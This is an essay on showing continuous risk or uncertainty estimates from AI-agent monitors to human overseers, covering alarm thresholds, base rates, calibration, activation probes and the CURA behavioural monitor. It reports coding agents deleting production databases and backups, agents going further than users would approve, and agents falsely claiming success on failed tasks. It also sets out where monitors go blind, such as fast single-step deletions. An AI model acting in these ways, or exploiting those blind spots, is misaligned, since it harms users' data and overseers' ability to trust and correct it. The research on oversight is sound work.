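# How AI systems should display continuous risk or uncertainty estimates to human overseers

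## What overseers are shown, and how the worth of an alarm is measured

Human oversight of an AI system means watching what the system does and stepping in when it causes harm or is about to. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk AI systems. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) divide the job into monitoring and intervention, and judge it by whether harms become rarer and less severe. The person doing this job, the overseer, can seldom follow every step the system takes. Engineers therefore add a monitor, which is separate software that scores the system's behaviour, and a display that conveys the score by sight, sound or touch. The display may be a binary alarm with two states (normal and alert), a staged alarm with three or more levels, or a continuous display such as a needle, a percentage or a colour that shifts smoothly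 with the score.

Designers of cockpits and chemical plants have worked for decades on how to display risk and uncertainty. The same problem now arises with AI agents, which are language models that can run commands, edit files and send messages. People who supervise these agents often do not notice when they should look more closely. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people working with a coding agent, participants were often highly confident while missing defects that caused no visible failure.

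### An agent clears a disk

A company server is running out of disk space, and an engineer asks an agent to free some. The agent may delete temporary files, old logs and leftover build output, but not backups. It lists the folders, sorts them by size and finds a large one called "db_old" that nobody has touched for eight months. The folder could be junk or hold the only copy of last year's customer database. The overseer has the agent's commands on one screen, other work on another, and a button that pauses the agent.

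In one such accident, in April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small software company, and all its backups with a single call to the cloud provider, according to the founder's account in Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given*. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. Of the incidents and demonstrated attacks in those reports, 39% were deletions, and in 40% of the cases with a known outcome nobody could fully undo the harm. People are more likely to report a disaster than a near miss, so these shares show how bad such failures get but are weak evidence of how common they are.

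A display for this overseer could show any of three quantities, which are easy to confuse because each could appear as the same green-to-red bar.

An *uncertainty estimate* is a graded measure of how likely the agent is to be wrong, here about which folders are backups. A reading of 30% on "db_old" means there are three chances in ten that the agent has misjudged the folder. The reading doesn't measure how much harm a mistake would do, and it can be near zero while the agent does something terrible. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes a safety check for its coding agent, Claude Code, distinguishes honest mistakes, such as taking a shared resource for a test copy, from overeager behaviour, in which the agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve. An overeager agent may correctly identify the folder as a backup and delete it anyway,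 because the disk is full and the user asked for space.

A *risk estimate* covers how likely a loss is and, in most versions, how bad it would be. In the simplest version, the monitor multiplies the two. A 40% chance of deleting a scratch file that takes half an hour to rebuild comes to 12 minutes of expected loss. A 2% chance of deleting a database that takes 500 hours to rebuild comes to ten hours. The overseer should therefore stop the agent for the database but not for the scratch file. Multiplying works for hours but may not work for points on a rating scale. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) graded harm from 0, a fully reversible action in the local workspace, through 7, such as deleting rows from a production database, to 10, irreversible harm to the whole company. A 10 on such a scale is worse than a 5, but nobody has established that it is twice as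 bad.

*Distance to a forbidden action* is the smallest number of further steps that would bring the agent to something it must not do. An agent that has written a delete command but not run it is one step away, while one that is listing folders still has to choose a folder and write the command. This measures opportunity rather than likelihood, since an agent with deletion rights can spend a whole afternoon one command away from deleting the backups and never do it. A step counter would have given almost no notice at PocketOS, where the entire path was one call. Counting steps also requires the monitor to recognise the forbidden action, which is hard. As Zhong and colleagues point out, an agent can delete a file with the standard delete command, an option of the search command or a line of Python, and filters that match the text of commands miss many of these routes.

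### Four outcomes and a threshold

Whichever quantity the monitor estimates, an alarm needs a threshold, the value at which the display changes level or raises an alert. Signal detection theory, which Gaube and colleagues apply to the overseer's monitoring as a whole, distinguishes four possible outcomes. *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) sets them out for automated aids. If the agent is about to delete a backup, an alarm is a hit and silence is a miss. If the action involves only an ordinary log file, an alarm is a false alarm and silence is a correct rejection. The hit rate is the share of dangerous actions that set off the alarm, and the false alarm rate is the share of safe actions that do. The base rate is the share of all actions that are dangerous, which depends on the agent and its work, not on the monitor.

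Lowering the threshold raises the hit rate and the false alarm rate together. How good a bargain the designer can strike between them depends on sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), which measures how well the monitor separates dangerous from safe actions wherever the threshold lies. The usual formula is

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false alarm rate}),$$

where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A monitor that guesses has a d′ of zero. One that catches 90% of dangerous actions and flags 5% of safe ones has a d′ of about 2.9.

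Reducing both missed hazards and false alarms requires a better monitor, because moving the threshold reduces one only by increasing the other. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested models that estimate the probability that a proposed action breaks each of a user's rules, with the threshold at 0.5. Adding examples and counterexamples to the rules raised the share of hazards that one model detected from 89.3% to 98.2% and lowered the share of harmless actions it interrupted from 30.6% to 4.8%. However, the actions were synthetic, and Beno works for a company that is building such a gate as a product.

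An estimate is calibrated when its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so about 70% of the folders marked 70% likely to be backups are backups. This is different from separating dangerous commands from safe ones. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a gauge that reads 0.1% for every command is perfectly calibrated, but it is useless because it gives every command the same reading. A monitor could also rank every dangerous command above every safe one and still show probabilities ten times too high. A binary alarm built on that monitor would work perfectly once someone found the right threshold, but the percentages would mislead an overseer who read them. Calibration therefore matters far more for a continuous display than for an alarm.

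"Calibration" is also used more loosely. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses the phrase "some calibration" because Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This pattern is encouraging, but it does not test any stated probability against an outcome, and Anthropic warns against reading too much into it.

### Why most alerts are false when danger is rare

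An overseer who hears an alarm wants to know the chance that it is true. That is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts with a dangerous event behind them:

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{false alarms}} = \frac{h\,b}{h\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

Here h is the hit rate, f the false alarm rate and b the base rate. Suppose the monitor on the company server catches 90% of dangerous actions and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, and that one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of 100,000 actions, 100 are dangerous and the monitor catches 90 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 safe actions. The overseer receives 5,085 alerts, of which 90 are true, a PPV of about 1.8%. If the agent takes 200 actions a day, the overseer receives about ten alerts a day and a true one every five or six days.

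Raising the hit rate would barely improve the PPV here. A monitor that caught every dangerous action, with the same 5% false alarm rate, would have a PPV of 2.0%. Keeping the original hit rate but cutting the false alarm rate to 0.5% would raise the PPV to 15%. The false alarm rate matters more because safe actions outnumber dangerous ones by 999 to 1, so flagging even a small fraction of them produces far more false alarms than hits. Calibration does not help either. On a calibrated display, the risk estimates for these 5,085 alerts would average 1.8%, and the gauge would almost always be close to zero.

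The numbers are invented, but they are not far from measured ones. Anthropic reports that the quick first stage of its check on Claude Code wrongly flags 8.5% of safe actions and misses 6.6% of dangerous ones. The full check, in which a model reasons about whatever the first stage flagged, wrongly flags 0.4% and misses 17%. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, about 1% of the first stage's alerts would be true, compared with about 17% of the full check's. The miss rates are rough because they are based on only 52 real cases. As for the base rate, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of nearly a million sampled agent actions were irreversible, including actions such as emailing a customer. The share that were also unwanted must be much smaller.

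Most people get this arithmetic wrong without help. They hear that an alarm catches 90% of dangers and conclude that an alert is 90% likely to be true, an error known as the base-rate fallacy. Du and colleagues describe an airport scanner that is right 95% of the time, both for bags with a threat and for bags without one. If 1% of bags contain a threat, only 16% of its alarms are true. This is easier to see by counting cases than by multiplying probabilities. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* counts cases for a medical test: of 1,000 people, one is ill and tests positive, and about ten healthy people also test positive, so a positive result means roughly a 9% chance of illness. Du and colleagues advise designers to give operators the predictive value and to avoid presenting hit rates directly. People also misjudge what a warning is worth to them. In a laboratory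 experiment reported in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality* (Ugarov et al., 2026), the amount people would pay for a warning signal tracked its actual value only weakly.

A monitor's predictive value falls as the events it warns about become rarer, so making an agent safer can make its alarms less believable. Meyer and Bitan (2002), in *Why better operators receive worse warnings*, showed that skilled operators prevent many of the events that should trigger a warning, so the warnings they do receive are more often false. In the server example, if the engineer writes clearer instructions and dangerous actions drop to one in 10,000, the PPV of the same monitor falls from 1.8% to 0.2%.

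### What false alarms do to the overseer

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, distinguish compliance, which is acting when the system alerts, from reliance, which is not acting when it is silent. On the company server, only ten of the 94,915 actions that raise no alert are dangerous, about one in 9,500, but an overseer who relies completely on the system's silence will miss all ten. In theory, false alarms reduce only compliance and misses reduce only reliance, but the evidence that Manzey and colleagues review is mixed, and in several experiments false alarms reduced both.

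The damage to compliance is called the cry-wolf effect, in which people respond to alerts more slowly, or stop responding, after many false alarms. This is partly sound inference, since an overseer who assumes that any given alert on the server is false will be right 98% of the time. Whether ignoring the alert is sensible depends on the stakes. If checking an alert takes one minute, the overseer spends about 50 minutes for each true one, which is worthwhile if a lost backup would destroy a week of work. An overseer who compared the time and the stakes in this way would check every alert or, where the stakes were low enough, none.

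Many people instead match their responses to the odds, answering about 80% of alarms when about 80% are true. At a PPV of 1.8%, an overseer who did this by checking 1.8% of the alerts at random would find only one or two of the 90 dangerous actions. This extrapolation is uncertain because the lowest PPV that Manzey and colleagues tested was 10%, and their laboratory participants were not guarding anything real.

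### Why designers turned to graded signals

A designer who fears missing a disaster sets the alarm threshold low. *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) describes this as common practice and a main source of false alarms. The table below shows the effect of changing the threshold in the company server example, with the same monitor and the same 100,000 actions. It assumes that the scores of safe and dangerous actions follow bell curves of equal width.

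| Threshold | Dangerous actions caught, of 100 | False alarms | Alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99 | about 27,400 | 0.4% |
| Middle | 90 | about 5,000 | 1.8% |
| High | 64 | about 500 | 11% |

None of the rows is attractive, and a binary alarm forces the designer to pick one. In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed keeping more than one threshold and showing the overseer which of them the score has passed. With the middle and high thresholds, the overseer would see about 560 red alerts, of which one in nine is true, and about 4,500 amber alerts, of which one in 170 is true. The monitor is no better at telling dangerous actions from safe ones, but the overseer can give full attention to the red alerts, which contain 64 of the 90 dangerous actions and make up a ninth of all alerts. Wiczorek and colleagues add that an amber warning means only that something might be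 wrong, so an overseer who checks and finds nothing may not count it as the system's error, and may keep trusting the red alerts.

The drawback is that an overseer who learns to skip amber will miss all 26 of the dangerous actions there. A binary alarm would have given those 26 the same signal as the other 64. A continuous display has no fixed levels, so the overseer has to choose the reading at which to act.

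## How a running risk estimate is computed

A gauge, a staged alarm and a binary alarm all depend on a number that a monitor updates while the agent works. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* (Schwettmann, 2025) argues that people who run a deployed AI system should continuously measure how close it is to failure and what brings it closer. The monitor can't observe that closeness directly, so it has to infer it from other signals, which could be the agent's own report, the probabilities of the words it produces, the confidence it states, its behaviour on the computer, or the activity inside the model.

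### The agent's own report

Asking an agent how a task went takes almost no effort. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliable the answer is on 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark in which an agent operates a desktop computer by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing. The agent's average score was 82.9, against a human reference of 72.4. It fully solved 290 tasks and failed 71. In 64 of the failures it claimed success, and 61 of those claims mentioned no obstacle. In the other seven, it ran out of steps six times and a content filter stopped it once. The agent never used its command for declaring failure in about 9,100 calls.

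Overall, 81% of the agent's success claims were true, but the false ones were concentrated in the long runs. Claims made within ten steps were right 88% of the time, compared with only 41% of those made after more than fifty steps. An overseer who relies on these claims is therefore most likely to be misled in the runs where the agent struggled most.

Some of this may come from the instructions rather than the model. Under its prompt, the agent could use the failure command only for unrecoverable errors and was not to question an earlier stage's verdict that the task was feasible. That verdict was wrong on seven tasks. On four of them, the agent wrote in its reasoning that the task was impossible but still deferred to the verdict. Kumar and colleagues ran a weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, on the same tasks. It declared failure 142 times, though only 45% of its success claims were true. Kumar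 and colleagues interpret the contrast as a drawback of greater capability, but I would not rely much on that interpretation because the two systems also differ in design.

The reasoning an agent writes while working is more informative than its closing claim. Kumar and colleagues searched this reasoning for sixteen patterns fixed in advance, such as "different approach" and "not working". At least one appeared in 83% of the failed runs and 45% of the successful ones. One failed run included "Wait, I've been going in circles" before claiming completion. But failed runs were 2.4 times as long on average, which gave these phrases more chances to appear. An alarm that went off at every such phrase would also interrupt nearly half of the successful runs.

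### Token probabilities and stated confidence

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each one before producing it. A monitor can average these probabilities over an answer and treat an improbable answer as doubtful. This takes little computation, though commercial providers often withhold the probabilities. But a token probability measures how predictable the wording was. A delete command has a standard form, so its tokens can be highly predictable even when it names the wrong folder.

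*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of extracting confidence from models that answer short factual questions. One measure was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Scores from token probabilities reached 0.81 for the model gpt-oss-120b on one set of questions. The method did much worse on agents. In the OSWorld runs, token probabilities predicted failure no better than run length. For the weaker agent, they separated true from false success claims with an AUROC of at most 0.69, below several measures that needed no access to the model.

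A monitor can also ask the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, gpt-5-mini's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.81 but differed from the observed accuracy by 29 percentage points on average. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) found calibration errors of up to 44% across five commercial models, and the errors varied greatly with the conversation and the subject. Such percentages can help someone decide which answers to check first, but would badly mislead anyone who took them at face value.

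A system can estimate uncertainty by asking a model the same question several times and measuring how far the answers agree. This gave better calibration for gpt-5-mini, with an average error of 26 points on SimpleQA and 11 on an easier set, but it requires running the model several times. The method is also more limited for agents, because an agent can propose a command repeatedly to check for agreement but can't repeat an action such as deleting a folder to compare the results.

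Most of these methods estimate whether the model has answered a factual question correctly. They don't detect overeager behavior, because an agent can have its facts about a folder right and still delete it without being asked to.

### Probes on internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. The model computes these numbers anyway, so a probe adds very little computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) gives a figure of about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a probe that reads every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model. The model itself performs tens of billions of operations per token.

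*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* is one of many recent works that use the linear probe, the simplest kind. The 2026 paper writes its score for token t in the form

$$z_t = w^\top h_t + b,$$

where h is the activation at that token, w is a list of weights of the same length and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each number in the activation by its weight, adds the products and adds the constant. If an activation had only two numbers, 2 and −1, with weights 1.5 and 0.5 and a constant of −1, the score would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5. Real activations have thousands of numbers. To find the weights, engineers collect texts with and without the property they care about, such as deception, and fit the probe to separate them. A score above zero then marks the property. An S-shaped function, the sigmoid, can squeeze the score into the range from 0 to 1, where 1.5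 becomes 0.82.

This gives one score per token, which some researchers display directly. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, colours the text. A gauge needs a single score for the whole command or conversation, and the method of combining the token scores matters a good deal. Suppose an agent produces 1,000 tokens, nearly all of which score −1. In one case they include a ten-token delete command in which every token scores 5, and in the other they include a single harmless word that happens to score 5.

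| How the monitor combines the token scores | With the delete command | With the stray word |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | −0.94 | −0.99 |
| Highest single token | 5 | 5 |
| Highest average of any ten tokens in a row | 5 | −0.4 |

With an alarm threshold of zero, the overall average misses the command, the highest single-token score raises a false alarm over the word, and the ten-token window gets both cases right. I chose the numbers to suit the window, but single words also cause false alarms in real probes. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) gave their probe a question about a customer who had collected a food delivery through the emergency exit doors. The probe classified the question as high-stakes, but changed its classification when they removed the word "emergency". *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful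 Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports similar errors when players discuss strategy in a game.

The best way to combine token scores into one estimate depends on the task. McKenzie and colleagues used probes to detect conversations that could lead to serious harm, a judgment that often depends on the whole conversation. Averages worked best, particularly one in which the probe learns how much weight to give each token. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) covers the detection of requests for help with cyberattacks, which may take up only a few lines of a very long prompt. The learned average raised too many false alarms on this task, so the paper turns to methods that use the highest-scoring token or short window.

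The best probe that McKenzie and colleagues built had a mean AUROC of 0.916 on six sets of conversations it had not trained on. At a threshold that flagged 1% of the low-stakes conversations, it caught 43% of the high-stakes ones. The best of the language-model monitors, which need far more compute, caught 55%. These figures slightly overstate the probe's accuracy, because the researchers had removed ambiguous cases from the test sets. The probe also detects high stakes rather than misconduct, so its reading might stay high all afternoon on the company server simply because the work involves databases.

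Google DeepMind already uses probes in Gemini to detect misuse by users. Kramár and colleagues at the company found that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones, which is a problem for agents because their histories grow with every step. One remedy was to trust the probe when its score was very high or very low and pass the cases in between to a language model. Together they made fewer errors than either did alone, and the language model was needed for only about 8% of cases, although the error bars were wide.

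A probe can also detect errors better than the model's own confidence does. *Legible Failures* (2026) compared the two at detecting when a model mixes up which detail in a prompt belongs to which entity. Across six models, a probe fitted once and not retrained kept an average lead of 0.10 over confidence when the researchers changed the vocabulary, the surrounding prose or the amount of distracting material. For one model, the probe did worse than confidence in part of the testing. *Telling FIBS* (2026) extends probes to sabotage and deception, using larger designs that read several layers and many tokens together.

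### CURA, a monitor that watches behaviour

CURA, the system that Kumar and colleagues built, needs neither activations nor token probabilities. It reads the record that the agent's software already keeps, including screenshots, actions, timings and written reasoning. At each step it updates six signals:

- how often the agent's reasoning in the last ten steps contained one of the sixteen patterns
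- how many tokens the agent produced
- how unusual the step was in duration, tokens, length of reasoning and change on screen, compared with steps in successful runs that used the same kind of tool
- how far the next screen differed from the one that a simple model, trained on successful runs, predicted
- how the agent's visits are spread over the different screens it has seen
- how new the current screen is compared with earlier ones

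These signals come in different units, so CURA expresses each as a number of standard deviations above or below its usual value and adds them up:

$$S_t = \sum_j \text{sign}_j \, \frac{s_{j,t} - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

Here s is the value of signal j at step t, and μ and σ are that signal's average and standard deviation, which CURA takes from successful runs. The sign is +1 if a high value suggests trouble and −1 if it suggests progress. If successful steps average 500 tokens with a standard deviation of 200, a step with 900 tokens adds 2 to the score. A screen whose novelty is one standard deviation above average subtracts 1, because an agent that has stopped reaching new screens is often stuck.

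One bad step means little, since successful agents also hit dead ends. CURA therefore accumulates the step scores with a rule called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which dates from a 1954 paper on continuous inspection:

$$W_0 = 0, \qquad W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + S_t - k)$$

The running total W rises when the step score exceeds the allowance k and falls when it does not. With k = 0.5 and invented scores for five steps, the rule works like this:

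| Step | Score S | Change, S − 0.5 | Running total W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.1 | +0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.9 | +0.4 | 1.0 |
| 4 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 1.6 | +1.1 | 1.2 |

An alarm with a threshold of 1.1 would go off at step five. The allowance makes W drift back towards zero during ordinary work, because the average score in successful runs is about zero. The floor at zero stops a good start from offsetting later increases in W, which could hide trouble. Without the floor, W would have reached only 0.9 at step five, and the alarm would not have gone off.

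To set the real threshold, Kumar and colleagues decide what share of successful runs they are willing to interrupt, say 10%. They then test thresholds on held-out successful runs, from highest to lowest. A threshold passes only if it raises so few false alarms that luck is unlikely to explain them. With 100 runs and a 10% limit, for example, a threshold with four false alarms would pass, but one with five would not. The procedure stops at the first threshold that fails and keeps the last one that passed. This guarantees with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate on runs of the same kind is no higher than the limit. The procedure needs no examples of failure, which helps when failures are rare, but its guarantee therefore covers only false alarms, and a monitor that never went off would satisfy it.

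| Limit on false alarms | Threshold for W | Successful runs flagged | Failures detected | Median steps left after the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 42.70 | 2.4% | 28.2% | 42 |
| 10% | 16.97 | 6.6% | 42.3% | 31 |
| 20% | 5.47 | 15.9% | 60.6% | 19 |

At the 10% limit, CURA flagged 30 of the 71 failures and 19 of the 290 successes, so about 61% of its alarms were correct. If the agent had failed one task in 100 rather than one in five, and CURA had flagged the same shares of failures and successes, only about 6% of its alarms would have been correct. Kumar and colleagues repeated the whole procedure 200 times, testing the thresholds on fresh successful runs, and got similar rates. CURA flagged 41% of failures and 5.6% of successes.

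Some of this performance may come from failing agents running for longer rather than from the six signals. On completed runs, a composite of eight signals had an AUROC of 0.828, while total token count alone had 0.802, a difference that was not statistically significant. The evidence for CURA is stronger during the run, when an overseer can still act. At the 10% limit, it detected 41% of failures, compared with 34% for an alarm based on tokens alone, a gap of about five failures. At the 20% limit the figures were 56% and 38%, but at 5% the token alarm was slightly ahead. With only 71 failures from one agent on one benchmark, I would treat the six signals as promising and the token count as the baseline that any more elaborate monitor should beat.

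CURA is good at detecting agents that are struggling. It detected 61% of failures on tasks across several applications, 22% on browser tasks, and none of the five failures in the document editor and the media player. Most of the failures it missed ended quickly and without visible trouble. The accumulation rule makes missing quick failures almost inevitable, because with a threshold of 16.97, an agent that scored a worrying 2 at every step would need twelve steps to set off the alarm. In one document task, the agent's plan rested on false assumptions about the formatting, but the agent carried it out smoothly and its behaviour was no different from that of a successful run.

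CURA estimates the chance that the task will fail. On the company server, it would probably catch an agent that spent forty steps trying and failing to free space. It would probably miss an agent that found "db_old" on step three and deleted it on step four, because the deletion would free plenty of disk space and so complete the task.

Kumar and colleagues also tested what to do with an alarm. Stopping the agent every time, at a slightly different threshold, cut the share of tasks it fully solved from 80.3% to 72.3%, because some of the interrupted runs would have succeeded. In another test, the alarm called in a stronger model to correct the agent. This rescued 23 of 70 failed tasks while using the stronger model on 38 of them. Rerunning all 70 with the stronger model as planner also rescued 23. The two arrangements differed in more than their timing, so the equal results don't show that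 the alarms came at the right moments. Neither arrangement tested help from a person.

### From a score to a probability

A W of 12 is worse than a W of 6, but neither is a probability. A probe's score isn't one either, though people will read it that way because the sigmoid puts it between 0 and 1. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probes mostly underestimated the stakes, by amounts that differed from one set of conversations to another. To select the most doubtful cases for a second monitor, they chose those with scores near the median, because a score of 0.5 did not reliably mark the point of greatest doubt.

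Recalibration turns such a score into a probability by comparing it with what happened in the past. Suppose an engineer has records of 1,000 runs and notes the value of W at step 15 in each:

| W at step 15 | Runs | Runs that later failed | Probability to display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | 700 | 35 | 5% |
| 5 to 17 | 200 | 50 | 25% |
| Above 17 | 100 | 60 | 60% |

In practice, engineers often fit a smooth curve instead of using three bands, which also avoids a jump from 5% to 25% when W creeps past 5. As long as the curve always rises, recalibration leaves the order of the cases, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged. (How many levels to cut the probability into is a separate choice.)

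The method relies on counting failures, but dangerous actions are rare, so there are few failures to count. Among 1,000 cases marked 1%, the engineer would expect ten failures, but chance could easily produce seven or thirteen. Even a large company may have only a few dozen real cases of deleting a production database. That is too few to estimate the risk to the nearest percent, so displaying it that precisely would be misleading.

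Recalibration also assumes that future cases will resemble past ones. That assumption fails if the base rate changes, even if the scores still rank cases just as well. McKenzie and colleagues tested their probes on sets in which half of the conversations were high-stakes. If a monitor perfectly calibrated on such a set displays 90%, the odds are nine to one. On a server where one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the monitor would still display 90% for the same evidence, although the probability would be about 0.9%.

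The scores can also shift. When Kumar and colleagues applied CURA, without refitting it, to runs in which a stronger model did the planning, its AUROC fell to 0.717 and its false alarm rate tripled. The guarantee no longer held, because it applied only to runs like those used to set the threshold. Even after refitting, the full combination of signals ranked the weaker agent's runs slightly worse than run length did. That agent tended to fail by repeating itself, whereas the stronger one's failed runs looked orderly but ended with a false claim. A new model, prompt or kind of task is therefore a reason to recalibrate, because the old percentages are unreliable until then.

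A capable system may make its monitors less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Smoothing

Scores that change with every token or step make a needle jump about. A common remedy is the exponential moving average, which mixes each new score z with the previous reading r:

$$r_t = a\,z_t + (1 - a)\,r_{t-1}$$

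The weight a sets how quickly the reading follows the score. Kramár and colleagues describe a probe that uses 0.5, while *Segment-Level Coherence* uses 0.1. If the score has been 0 for a long time, a single stray score of 1 raises the reading to 0.5 with the larger weight but only to 0.1 with the smaller one, so the smaller weight gives a much steadier reading. If the score instead jumps to 1 and stays there, the reading passes 0.8 after three updates with the larger weight and after sixteen with the smaller.

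Smoothing can improve detection as well as appearance. *Constitutional Classifiers++* got its best results from probes that combined smoothed scores with extra weight on the highest-scoring tokens during training. Whether the delay from smoothing matters depends on what the monitor is averaging. Sixteen tokens are about a line of text, but sixteen steps of an agent like the one in the OSWorld runs take nearly two minutes, at about seven seconds per model call.

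Smoothing suits problems that build up over many steps, but it is dangerous when a single step causes the harm, as at PocketOS. Averaging dampens the high score from one terrible command just as it dampens a stray high score. For an irreversible action, the monitor should score the command before it runs and send that score to the display unsmoothed.

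## Two levels, several levels or a continuous scale

The choice between two levels, several levels and a continuous scale matters most when the overseer has no other evidence. Suppose an engineer has five seconds to pause an AI agent before it deletes "db_old", which is too little time to open the folder. The display is then the engineer's only evidence about that command, just as an icing alert may be a pilot's only sign of ice. An overseer in this position can't separate dangerous commands from safe ones better than the monitor does, and can easily do worse, for example by acting on some alerts and ignoring identical ones.

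The experiment that started this line of work came close to that situation. In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz had people do a manual tracking task while judging from a few numbers on the screen whether a signal was present. An automatic monitor judged the same numbers and gave its verdict as a colour or in synthetic speech. The verdict had either two levels or four (two grades of alert and two of all-clear). Wickens and Colcombe report in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* that the four-level verdicts improved people's judgements about the signal when the tracking was hard, but made no difference to the tracking. The participants could also read the numbers, so the experiment doesn't show what people do when they have only the alarm.

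### How people answer an alarm they cannot check

Manzey and colleagues had 56 students run a simulated chemical plant. About six times a minute a container arrived, a light turned green or, as an alarm, red, and the student had five seconds to send the container for rework or let it pass. Between containers they ordered supplies, which took mental arithmetic. Nothing on the screen showed whether an alarm was true. The students worked in five groups, whose alarms were true 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the time. They practised on 100 containers, with a buzzer after every mistake, and then saw the alarm's actual record, so they knew how far to trust a red light.

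By the last 100 containers, the average share of alarms that students answered ranged from about 16% for the least reliable alarm to almost all for the two most reliable ones. The averages for the three least reliable alarms resembled *probability matching*, in which people match their response rate to the odds that an alarm is true, but the individual records did not. Of the 35 students whose alarms were true half of the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them and three answered practically all of them. Manzey and colleagues call both patterns *extreme responding*. The other 16 students answered some alarms and ignored others, but they didn't match the odds closely either. On average, they answered 20% of alarms when 10% were true and 66% when half were true.

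An average response rate is a poor predictor of what a particular overseer will do. If two overseers receive the same number of alerts and together answer half of them, each may be answering half of their own, or one may be answering all of theirs and the other none.

Matching feels like a fair compromise, but it costs accuracy. If 70% of alarms are true and nothing distinguishes the true ones, someone who answers all of them is right 70% of the time. Someone who answers a random 70% is right in

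$$0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 58\%$$

of cases. When only 30% of alarms are true, the same sum shows that ignoring all of them beats answering 30%. This holds if a needless repair and a missed fault are equally bad, as they were under the students' payment scheme. Ignoring the alarm also left more time for the other task, and the three groups with the least reliable alarms did complete more orders.

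The students were less suspicious of the green light, and started to override it only in the groups where it was right less than 80% of the time. That tolerance helps explain what happened when the same laboratory divided the red light into grades.

### Three and four levels

Wiczorek and colleagues tested 44 students on the same simulated plant, giving each one of three displays. Thirty of every 100 containers were faulty. All three displays used the same monitor, which had a d′ of 1.7 and raised 68 alerts per 100 containers. The binary display showed all 68 in red. The three-level display showed the weaker alerts in yellow, with the message that the molecular weight was "potentially too high". The four-level display split those weaker alerts into amber ("probably too high") and yellow. As before, the students had practised and knew the true odds for each colour.

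| Display | Colour of alert | Alerts shown | Share true | Alerts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | Red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Three levels | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| Three levels | Yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Four levels | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| Four levels | Amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| Four levels | Yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |

Grading the alerts had a large effect on which ones students answered. Students with four levels made significantly fewer wrong decisions than students with three, who made significantly fewer than students with the binary alarm. Grading did not make students answer more alerts overall. The totals were 38, 28 and 29, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

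The improvement came from fewer needless repairs. The number of missed faults did not differ significantly between the displays, and Wiczorek and colleagues stress that misses are the more dangerous error. An overseer using such a display to supervise an agent would make fewer needless interruptions, but this experiment gives no good reason to expect the overseer to miss fewer harmful actions, such as deleting backups.

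People using the four-level display missed faults when they didn't respond to yellow alerts. About six of the 34 yellow alerts were true, but people responded to only one of the 34. A yellow alert that is false 82% of the time indicates safety about as reliably as a green light that is right 82% of the time, and the students in the earlier experiment had relied on green lights of that quality. Wiczorek and colleagues suspected that their own students had likewise treated yellow as green, and amber as red. If so, the four levels worked as two with a better-placed threshold, and a binary alarm with that threshold should do just as well.

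### The case for a stricter alarm

*Do we really need more stages?* (Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey, 2019) tested this idea with 60 students, 59 of whom were included in the analysis. It compared the three earlier displays with a new binary alarm whose threshold lay between yellow and amber. The new alarm, called the strict alarm here, raised only 34 alerts per 100 containers, compared with 68 for the old binary alarm, called the sensitive alarm. Of the strict alarm's alerts, 69% were true. It missed about seven of the 30 faulty containers, while the sensitive alarm missed about one.

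Users of the strict alarm missed fewer faults than users of any other display, even though the alarm itself missed more. All the strict alarm's users had the same number of misses and needless repairs, as they would if they simply followed the light. With the sensitive alarm, most people responded to some alerts and ignored others. Of the 14 people with four levels, 10 ignored nearly all yellow alerts, and half of the group responded to nearly all amber ones. Many of them in effect used the four-level display as a strict alarm, but less consistently than the designers' version.

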